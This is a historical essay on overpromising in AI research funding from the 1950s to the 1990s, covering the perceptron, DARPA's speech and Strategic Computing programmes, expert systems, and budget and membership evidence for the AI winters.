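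The Navy wanted publicity for its own reasons. Yovits told Olazaran about three decades later that a government organisation has to issue press releases to keep public support: "If you do something good, you should publicise it, leading then to more support." This is unusually direct testimony from a funding official that each sponsor in a chain has to persuade the next. Yovits did not say that the Navy had asked Rosenblatt to exaggerate. The laboratory at Cornell also welcomed the coverage, but Rosenblatt came to regret the event. In 1962 he complained that the popular press had fallen to the task like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster.

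Rosenblatt's reputation for extravagant claims comes largely from his competitors. An unnamed scientist quoted by the historian Pamela McCorduck called him "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences and in the mid-1960s began a book with Seymour Papert, also of MIT, on what perceptrons could not do. Both men have said openly that they were motivated in part by where research money was going. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", though the work did not seem to be going anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing funding and research effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts to use such networks. Funder pressure can therefore distort accusations of overpromising as well as promises, because a rival for the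 same money has a reason to remember a colleague's claims as wilder than they were.

The Navy paid for the Mark I, the physical perceptron that Rosenblatt's team started to build in 1958, and many other groups took up the idea. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert put the number of groups at perhaps a hundred and described the results as generally disappointing. According to Olazaran, the debate had been settled against neural networks by then, and it stayed settled for nearly twenty years. The technical limits were real, but the people who established them were competing with Rosenblatt for funds, so it is hard to explain the perceptron's decline simply as a backlash against the headlines of 1958.

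### An unreliable quotation

The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that had been building neural networks moved on to a robot called Shakey. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article about Shakey by Brad Darrach, which contained Minsky's disputed forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. According to the forecast, the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers.

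The quotation attributed to Minsky should not count as evidence of what AI researchers promised. If genuine, it would be among the boldest capability claims of the period, made by the head of a leading laboratory, and its last part sounds like a warning about the dangers of capable AI. But Minsky denied it, and without a recording or Darrach's notes we cannot tell whether he said it. The SRI researchers criticised the whole article. Charles Rosen, who led them, told Olazaran that Darrach had described Shakey fairly well but had also written "much rubbish" and made Minsky very angry. The article's other mistakes make Minsky's denial more believable, though he had an obvious interest in disowning a forecast that soon looked foolish.

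Minsky's memory was not always exact either. He told Olazaran in the interview that there had been "maybe thousands" of neural-network projects in the early 1960s, but his own book, twenty years earlier, had mentioned about a hundred groups. Such differences are common in recollections and are a good reason to prefer documents from the time.

Rosen said of the *Life* article, "We got a lot of notoriety from it!", and he thought it was good in some ways. Olazaran suspects that it helped SRI get funding. If so, researchers could benefit from an exaggeration they had not made and had publicly rejected.

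### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell addressed their audience directly rather than through a journalist. Simon gave the speech on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the society's journal printed it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The printed version listed Newell's affiliations as Carnegie and RAND. The Air Force, the Navy and the Ford Foundation supported the business school where Simon worked.

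Operations researchers used mathematics to solve well-defined problems of management and war, such as how to route supplies. Simon and Newell told them that computers could now take on problems nobody knew how to define so precisely, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but can fail. They made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would become chess champion, prove a new theorem and write music. Four decades later, a computer scientist asked for the source of the chess prediction, and Simon (1998) told him to read the whole article to understand the reasons for it.

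Simon's speech contains bolder statements than the four predictions. He told the banquet that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would increase until "in a visible future" it matched the range of the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. These claims are harder to test than a ten-year forecast, which can be checked on a known date, because a "visible future" has no date and whether a machine "thinks" depends on what one means by the word.

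Simon and Newell had real but narrow evidence for their predictions. The Logic Theorist had proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The General Problem Solver, which first ran in 1957, tackled several kinds of puzzle using methods that Simon and Newell thought people used. Proving a theorem that Russell and Whitehead had already stated falls far short of discovering an important new one. Simon and Newell believed their theory of thinking, so their predictions may have been honest, but the predictions were far more definite than two programs could justify.

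Richard Bellman, the mathematician who objected that this was not scientific writing, sent his letter from RAND. He and one of the men he criticised therefore worked for the same Air Force institute, which makes it hard to blame military money alone for the predictions. Bellman (1958) offered another explanation in *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He said that anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time should follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Bellman was joking, but optimism could plausibly earn a forecaster a reputation whether or not a grant is at stake.

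In their reply, Simon and Newell compared themselves favourably with Nostradamus and said they had a duty to alert society's leaders. By this account, they meant the forecast as a warning that would give people time to prepare. They would have given the same speech whether they sincerely wanted to warn people or wanted attention, and without private letters from 1957 it is difficult to tell which motive was stronger.

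Garvey's view that the predictions brought in ARPA's money has some merit. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, only weeks before the banquet, and the Defense Department founded ARPA in response. Officials who wanted to regain a technological lead might well have remembered being told that thinking machines had arrived.

But ARPA began its large-scale spending on AI only five years later, and the people involved gave other reasons for it. According to the National Research Council, Licklider asserted in 1964 that AI was central to the agency's mission because it was a key to advanced military command and control systems. Much of the money reached AI through larger computing projects such as Project MAC, whose main purpose was to let many people share one computer. Newell did not remember trying to get the money, and said in 1984 that support on ARPA's scale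 "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

Garvey's footnote for the claim cites a page of Paul Edwards's history *The Closed World*, but the claim needs a source closer to the event, such as an ARPA memorandum that mentions the predictions. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that public optimism in the late 1950s may have made Licklider's plans sound reasonable to his superiors. But the sponsors that certainly funded Simon and Newell's work, the Air Force and the Navy, were already doing so before the speech.

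The ten years ended in 1967 without a computer chess champion, and no machine beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Carnegie gained funding despite the broken promise. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the university's early success in computing and AI had won it substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Its sponsors seem to have judged the laboratory by its programs and students and paid little attention to a speech at a banquet.

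### Speech understanding

By 1971 Newell was telling a sponsor, Lawrence Roberts, then director of ARPA's computing office, to expect less. Roberts wanted a machine that would understand continuous speech, in which words run together without pauses, from any speaker and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Existing systems could recognise at most a few hundred separate words, and only after training on the speaker's voice. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended a second five-year project to follow.

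Roberts went ahead even though a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, again chaired by John Pierce, had opposed the project. By Roberts's account, Pierce said that a computer would never be able to understand human speech. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce had already denounced the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought otherwise. He worked for Bell Laboratories, which had studied speech for decades, so he knew the subject well and also had a rival programme to defend.

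Roberts's advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, supported the project but cut its target to 1,000 words, a tenth of what Roberts wanted. The machine would have to recognise these words only when a limited number of people spoke in a quiet room about a restricted subject. Here the official wanted more than the researchers would promise, the reverse of the usual story in which researchers oversell their work to officials. The board's caution was partly self-interested, since Newell's university became one of the main contractors and a lower target is easier to reach. But a laboratory that expects its sponsor to check the result in five years has good reason to promise less, and such checks are meant to encourage that caution.

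Five main groups received contracts: Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon showed two systems and Bolt, Beranek and Newman showed one. Nobody tested a fourth system, which SRI and the System Development Corporation had built together. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY performed best. It came closest to the 1971 target and may have exceeded it.

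HARPY still cannot be called a clear success, because nobody had worked out the details of the test when the programme began. "A restricted subject" could cover tasks that varied widely in difficulty, and recognising speech is easier when a program only has to choose among a few likely sentences than when it must handle any sentence. After the results came in, researchers and DARPA officials argued about how the contractors had run the tests. Some of them, including managers at the agency, concluded that the programme had missed its goals. DARPA ended it and did not fund the second five years.

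Licklider gave a different explanation in a 1988 interview. He said the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". He had sat on the board that set the objectives, so he was not a neutral witness, and he was speaking twelve years afterwards. But his explanation is consistent with the state of the technology. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie, went to IBM in 1975 and developed a program there with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed about an hour to decode a single sentence. An official who hoped to see a general give orders to a computer would not have been satisfied, even by a system that met the project's target. Ronald Ohlander's second-hand report that DARPA sacrificed the programme to newer projects is also consistent with Licklider's explanation.

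Whichever explanation is right, the researchers had lowered their sponsor's expectations at the start and arguably met them, but still lost the money. A broken promise therefore cannot be the whole cause of such a cut. Modest promises protect a laboratory only if the people who decide on renewal remember them and agree on how to test whether they were met. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it and its contractors agreed on the tests in advance.

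The long-term forecasts on both sides were poor. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program that took dictation in continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for. Its methods went back to the Bakers' work at Carnegie under the DARPA programme. Roberts had chosen an achievable goal but expected it about twenty years too early. Pierce, if Roberts reported him correctly, was wrong to think that no one could achieve it.

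### Who did the exaggerating

Roberts's figure was a sponsor's target, which is not quite a capability claim, but it implied that 10,000 words were within reach, so the comparison includes it. The *Life* quotation has a separate row because its source is in doubt.

| Episode | Researchers | Press office | Sponsor | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell's speech, 1957 | Made all the claims themselves | No part | No known part | No part |
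| Georgetown-IBM translation, 1954 | Dostert forecast success in three to five years, with some cautions | IBM circulated his forecast | Agencies believed it too readily | Mostly copied IBM; one probably added a prediction |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Rosenblatt overstated what he had achieved but was cautious about applications | The Navy held the event to win public support | Same as press office | Wrote lurid headlines; who first forecast a conscious machine is unclear |
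| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | Minsky denied the words | No known part | No known part | Probably Darrach |
| Speech understanding, 1971 | Cut the target to a tenth | No known part | Roberts wanted 10,000 words and any speaker | No known part |

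## Strategic Computing and the Japanese challenge, 1981 to 1993

DARPA ended its speech programme while it was changing the terms of its research funding. George Heilmeier, who became its director in 1975, asked what would count as success for every proposal and what its "mid-term exams" would be. He later recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions. He refused, and according to Roland and Shiman, the computing budget went from about 60 per cent basic research to nearly 60 per cent applied. Researchers could still get money for useful systems, but for large new sums they needed an argument that would persuade people outside DARPA, and the Japanese government gave them one in 1981.

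### The alarm over Japan

That October, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, with a budget of about $500 million. Engineers distinguished the earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips that each held an entire processor. Fifth-generation machines would use even denser chips and show something like human intelligence, including an ability to handle ordinary language. According to Garvey, the project focused on basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

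Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford knew the project well, because its planners had consulted him and drawn loosely on his speciality, expert systems. In an invited address at the Tokyo conference where the Japanese announced it, he praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he returned home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat it posed. The two messages are compatible, since a person can admire a project and also fear its success, but he argued for competition in the country where he raised his research money.

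In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a country's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so they thought it had to dominate computing, and they saw its project as a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. They warned that if the United States did nothing, it would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle and said the country's defence required it.

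Garvey argues that Feigenbaum turned to a threat because AI researchers had broken too many promises for anyone to accept another. A sponsor judges a promise by whether the speaker can deliver, but may pay to counter a rival who seems unlikely to succeed, because ignoring the rival is also risky. The speaker risks less too, because nobody will hold him responsible if the rival fails. But Feigenbaum's threat still depended on the old claim that intelligent machines were within reach, since Japan could not win the race otherwise. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed this out in a hostile review of the book, where he wrote that leading American researchers had described the same ambitions as close to realisation a quarter of a century earlier.

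Feigenbaum also stood to gain financially if others believed his warning. He had helped found Teknowledge, an expert-systems company, and he owned shares in another, IntelliGenetics, and sat on its board. When IntelliGenetics was running out of money in 1983, he suggested that it apply to DARPA's new programme. Both companies won contracts the next year. This does not show that he doubted the warning himself.

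### The programmes that followed

Judging by the dates in Roland and Shiman's history, the American programmes were probably not replies to the book, although Garvey presents them as replies that came "within months". Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, had heard about the Japanese plan before the book appeared and had written to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium whose members would jointly fund research. Strategic Computing also began before the book. Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director in the autumn of 1981 and wrote his first proposal in September 1982. He had been trying to increase IPTO's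 budget since 1979, and the Japanese project gave him a better argument for doing so.

Britain launched the Alvey programme, worth about $500 million, and the European Community launched ESPRIT, worth $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey describes an arms race in which the size of the American budget inspired the European one. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh gives the broader reason that politicians wanted to take advantage of a common belief at the time that microcomputers were about to create an "information society", in which leadership in computing would matter more than traditional manufacturing.

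Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, led MCC's most ambitious project, Cyc. He wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and he estimated that entering this knowledge would take 2,000 years of human work. His team found it impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge. A private company took over the project in 1994, as MCC was breaking up.

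### General technology or three machines

Kahn thought that three fields were ready for rapid progress: microchips, AI, and parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors working at once. He wanted to fund research in all three, mostly at universities, and let applications follow. His proposal of September 1982 would have cost between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and he expected only one or two military applications to reach "critical mass" in that time.

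Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from July 1981, had run a NASA space centre and wanted defined goals with dates. He took Kahn's idea privately to influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it, but told him that a request for $600 million or more would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Kahn objected that nobody can say in advance what research will find, just as the explorers Lewis and Clark could not have described their discoveries before they set out for the American West.

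Kahn made some concessions in May 1983. The second version of his plan named a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle, though it gave them less than a fifth of the money. It also included figures for the underlying technology, forecasting for example that signal processors would go from at most 50 million operations a second to a trillion by 1990. Kahn was therefore willing to make bold forecasts about components, but he resisted promising particular military machines by particular dates.

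Cooper still did not think he could sell the plan. While Kahn was in hospital that September, Cooper told Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, to rewrite it. She took a small team to a contractor's offices in Virginia and reversed Kahn's logic, so that the needs of three military applications would drive the development of the technology. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory", but he supplied the timelines it lacked.

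The pilot's associate would watch an aircraft's systems, assess threats and revise the mission plan, and the pilot would be able to talk to it. The battle management system would estimate an enemy fleet's strength, propose and simulate attacks, and explain its reasoning. The autonomous land vehicle would drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and applied 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

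Politics influenced DARPA's choice of machines. One criterion in its 1983 plan was a mix of applications that would involve all three armed services. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the three systems as intended to appeal to the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped to outline the systems, chose ideas that would "intrigue the military services" and that Kahn's technology seemed likely to support. The Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly agreed to build a land vehicle for the Army instead.

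### What Congress heard

DARPA's leaders changed their pitch to suit the audience. They told computer researchers about equipment and basic research first, then Japan, and military products last. For the armed services, they stressed the three applications. Congress heard about the applications too, but Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did most to win its support, although Kahn and Cooper believed that argument least.

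Both men had been to Japan to look at the project and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and claimed he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. This was an unusual kind of overpromising, because the inflated claim was about a rival's machines. It is also among the clearest evidence of funder pressure in the history of AI, since officials who needed money told a sponsor something they did not believe.

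The evidence is Cooper's recollection from after the Japanese project had disappointed, and Garvey notes that many American computer scientists were by then claiming never to have taken the project seriously. Cooper had less reason than most to invent such a story, because it amounts to admitting that he misled Congress.

Congress was easily persuaded. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended a substantially larger sum. President Reagan signed the appropriation that December. The programme that Congress approved was still full of promises, so the Japanese threat had only partly replaced them.

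### Who wanted the specific promises

Pressure for the specific promises came mainly from the agency. To set the land vehicle's schedule, Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI contracts, asked experienced computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought the answers far too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly settled for a schedule that they considered too hard, although he thought it too easy. Ohlander thought it "a real stretch". In the speech programme of 1971, too, an official had wanted more than the researchers would promise.

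The other applications show that the work did not require such exact targets. Air Force engineers kept the requirements for the pilot's associate loose so that the contractors could adjust their goals as they learned. The Navy set the requirements for the part of battle management that served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, and its officers tried out early versions in a room near the operations centre, using the same data that headquarters received.

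Researchers were partly responsible for the overpromising. Many of them, most funded by DARPA, had supplied the forecasts behind the plan's timelines, after DARPA asked them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. According to Roland and Shiman, computer scientists generally welcomed the money, doubted the claims and treated the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. One participant at a 1985 conference declared the programme already a success: "We've got the money." The agency and the researchers were also closely connected. Allen Newell said that "the guys who ran" IPTO "were ourselves", and he regarded Kahn as the researchers' agent in Washington.

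Some contractors made extravagant promises of their own. IntelliCorp, formerly IntelliGenetics, was a four-year-old company that had started out selling software to geneticists. It agreed for about $1.3 million to build a general tool for making expert systems. The tool was supposed to plan, schedule its own work, consider several hypothetical situations at once and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

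DARPA had paid for a Pentagon panel on military uses of the new technology, partly to win support for its programme. Two senior engineers on the panel put their doubts in writing. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, who had helped to build the country's computerised air defences, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than greater computing power. The panel's generally favourable report, which included their dissent, came out in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

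Most of this account comes from a history by Roland and Shiman that DARPA commissioned. The agency stopped funding the work before they had finished, partly because its computing director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland and Shiman never had complete access to DARPA's files, and they got better documents from the garages and attics of former staff. They had little reason to flatter the agency, but records they never saw might change the account.

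### The panel of 1984

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its 1984 meeting at the height of the boom. Start-ups were multiplying, the conference had begun to resemble a trade show, and anyone with a few months' experience in AI could find a well-paid job. Drew McDermott opened the panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing "deep unease" among researchers, who feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster.

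McDermott set his worst case five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately abandons computing. Every start-up fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI winter", so the term was not his own. It came from the "nuclear winter" that scientists feared would follow if soot from an atomic war blocked out the sun.

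Schank said on the same panel that the field now had to deliver what it had promised. Histories of AI usually credit Marvin Minsky with a similar warning to business people that year.

These prominent people described the danger accurately, but none of them could remove it. Congress had already approved the money because of the promises. A laboratory that lowered its claims would have lost contracts to its competitors without changing what the public expected of the field. At DARPA, Ohlander had doubts about the vehicle, but his job was to find contractors who would try to build it.

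### The land vehicle

The vehicle depended on computer vision, which had been a subject for laboratory research until 1983. A camera produces a mass of numbers, and a program has to work out which of them represent a road, a tree or a ditch, then repeat this for the next image before the vehicle has gone far. DARPA estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing machines could carry out 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

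DARPA planned a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations, and Kelly set demanding milestones so that the vehicle's needs would drive the research. This meant that everyone who worked on applications had to design systems around parallel computers and vision programs that did not yet exist. They could wait for the new technology and miss their dates, or meet the dates with equipment they could already buy and fail to test the new technology, which was the purpose of the exercise. Roland and Shiman, who call one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", report that people in the programme came to see such fixed targets as a trap, because projects used up their resources trying to stay exactly on course.

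Of DARPA's thirteen computer vision projects under way in mid-1986, two fed directly into the vehicle, which the aerospace company Martin Marietta was building. The other eleven went to Carnegie Mellon, which was to combine them into a more advanced system and hand it over later. In its 1987 plan for the second half of the programme, DARPA no longer promised a vehicle that could scout in changing surroundings by 1993. Even with faster computers, researchers still lacked methods for interpreting images as quickly and accurately as a person does. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987.

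### The collapse of expert systems

To build an expert system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if-then rules. They tested the rules on sample cases, traced each mistake back through the system's reasoning, and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The best-known commercial example, XCON, began with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into working computer systems. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

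Few other companies could repeat this, because expert systems were supposed to replace scarce experts but needed other scarce experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Other businesses bought the software and then found that they could not afford the staff to maintain it. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold and disputed idea, produced impressive prototypes and led to start-ups with close university connections. But customers could use relational databases, and companies such as Oracle prospered. Overpromising alone therefore does not explain why the market for expert systems collapsed.

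DARPA wanted to avoid building every expert system from scratch. An early medical program had taken twenty person-years of work to produce 475 rules, so the agency looked for a general-purpose tool that any user could fill with knowledge. It hoped eventually to run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. Ohlander had fifty proposals for work on expert systems and picked Teknowledge to build the tool. He added IntelliCorp when Conway insisted on a second attempt. Both companies made progress with the parts, but neither could make them work together as planned.

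In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office. He had argued in an encyclopedia article that year that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and did not rest on any general principles of intelligence. On his first trip to California, he gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. He let the existing contracts run out and offered no new ones. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived by going back to consulting and custom-built software.

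### How much of the worst case came true

Haigh judges that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". The details are more mixed.

| McDermott's worst case, 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail | DARPA gave up the land vehicle in 1987 but continued the programme until 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan at once leaves computing | American computer scientists called it a failure, but only after Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s |
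| Every start-up fails | Most did, though a few survived on custom work |
| Large companies lose interest | Many could not maintain their expert systems, and the market for the software collapsed |
| Nobody can get money for AI | DARPA refused more money for general expert-system tools but kept supporting speech and language research |
| Researchers rename their projects | DARPA moved its efforts under the name "high performance computing" |

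Several causes had little to do with broken promises. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and ordinary workstations became powerful enough to replace these machines. Efforts in Congress to reduce the deficit squeezed DARPA's budget from 1985, when Strategic Computing received $72 million of the $95 million it had planned. Conway, Cooper and Kahn all left that year, and for more than a year the programme had no office or leader of its own. During that time nobody was responsible for making the chips, computers and programs work together, which the whole plan depended on.

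The programme's defenders can also point to lasting results. By its end, DARPA's contractors had systems that recognised 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise. This met a target DARPA had set in 1983 and matched the vocabulary Lawrence Roberts had wanted in 1971. Work on understanding written English did better than planned. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, a DARPA-funded self-driving vehicle project, laid an important foundation for later vehicles, and research on parallel machines became the core of DARPA's next computing programme. The National Research Council regards long delays between research and successful products as typical of AI, and gives speech recognition as its example, so an assessment made in 1993 was bound to miss some of the benefits.

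These results support Kahn's view that general technology was the better investment. They do not excuse how DARPA sold the programme, because Congress had paid for machine intelligence and three military systems. Speech recognition also shows that setting a definite target was not always a mistake. Researchers had found in the late 1970s that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than they had thought, so the 1983 forecast for speech recognition was based on evidence, whereas the forecast for a vehicle that could see had no comparable support.

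DARPA's leaders never publicly compared the results with the promises. Roland and Shiman write that the leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to the "grand challenges" of high performance computing, most of them numerical. This makes it difficult to show that DARPA withdrew because researchers had misled it. Schwartz's article is the closest thing to an explanation from the sponsor at the time. He complained that AI had no general principles to build on, which would have been a reason to stop funding it even if nobody had exaggerated.

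## Budget and membership records: how large the downturns were

Popular histories of AI describe two winters, the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first never happened, and that online summaries have done more than scholarly history to spread the idea that it did. A field's funding, membership and public interest can move in different directions, so the two downturns have to be measured in several ways.

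### ARPA's money in the 1970s

Hans Moravec remembered ARPA cutting some contracts to almost nothing. The National Research Council found that the agency's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", although officials demanded more interim reports and more tangible results.

Both accounts can be true if ARPA ended particular projects and spent the money on others. When it closed the speech programme in 1976, the contractors together lost $3 million a year. The agency also moved money out of robotics after a Defense Department panel reviewed its AI research, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots. Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot project, built a new reputation in expert systems when the ARPA money ran out. The panel followed James Lighthill's sceptical review in Britain, but American researchers disagree about whether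 that review mattered. Saul Amarel said that "it didn't affect this country".

The council's finding is weaker evidence than a set of accounts would be. Its history gives no yearly figures for the 1970s and relies mainly on published work and interviews, with little from the agencies' own files. It also does not account for inflation. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so the same grant bought about a third less in 1978. Researchers could therefore have been short of money even if ARPA made no general cut.

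According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, ARPA's director, under pressure from Congress and the President, took away the IPTO head's independence in supporting basic research. Robert Kahn recalled that the office had started a programme to build centres of excellence in computer science. The agency phased the programme out after deciding "to not work on centers but to work on specific ideas".

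### The Mansfield Amendment

Part of that pressure came from a law named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from spending funds the act authorised on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The National Research Council dates this restriction to November 1969, while Haigh describes legislation of 1973. The statutes support the council's date. The President signed the act on 19 November 1969, and it covered a single budget year. In October 1970 Congress replaced the test with a looser one in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which allowed any research that the Secretary of Defense judged to have a "potential relationship" to military work. The notes to the *2013 US Code* trace the permanent rule to the 1970 act. The research title of the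 defence authorisation act for 1974, *Public Law 93-155* (1973), sets spending limits and contains no test of relevance. Haigh may have conflated the amendment with ARPA's renaming as DARPA, which he mentions in the next sentence.

Congress passed the law in 1969, not 1973, and had relaxed it before Lighthill began writing his review. The date affects the argument about a first winter because a law passed in 1973 would have coincided with the review and could look like part of the same reaction against AI.

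Its immediate effect on ARPA was also small, as the agency rejected none of its own projects. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out how the Defense Department was applying the rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force rejected 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, about 2 per cent of the research budget. The eventual loss was larger, because the services paid for most projects in yearly instalments.

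Reviewers usually rejected projects because the problem was not specifically military, a civilian agency was responsible for it, or the work was too far from any application. Broken promises were not among the usual reasons. The Air Force gave up a study of whistling swans it had funded in the hope of preventing collisions with aircraft. The Navy dropped research on tooth decay after fourteen years because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Judgements varied widely between reviewers. In astronomy, one official reinstated 73 of the 88 projects that Air Force reviewers had rejected.

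GAO thought ARPA had been lenient. It questioned a project to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural scientists, work that seemed to belong with the National Science Foundation. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to direct the agency towards military needs. He said the amendment's main effect was that ARPA now had to put each project's military relevance in writing.

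So the law probably changed how AI researchers justified their work more than how much money they received. It also encouraged members of Congress to ask why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers. Researchers could answer by describing military uses, which gave them a new reason to exaggerate how soon those uses would arrive.

### A growing society

Haigh's case against a first winter rests mainly on the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the American society for computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART was the main channel for AI news and research abstracts in the 1970s. Its membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by an average of about 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and about 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half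 between 1969 and 1978. By then, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

Other counts from the period also rose. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977. In Google's collection of English-language books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common between 1970 and 1980. Growth in its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually considered a golden age of AI.

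However, people could join SIGART out of interest in AI without having a grant to study it. SIGART's bulletin later described American AI research as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and "a diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. That last group could have accounted for much of the growth without attracting any research money. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded by American universities also rose from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 ten years later, according to Communications of the ACM. That increase alone cannot explain SIGART's growth, since more graduates should have enlarged the rest of the ACM too.

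Membership also doesn't measure AI's standing among other scientists. AI researchers won four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, but after Newell and Simon in 1975, none won until 1994. This looks like a loss of prestige, and Haigh thinks theoretical computer science replaced AI as the discipline's most intellectually prestigious area. But the gap includes the boom of the early 1980s, when sponsors were more generous than ever, so the prize is a poor guide to how funders saw the field.

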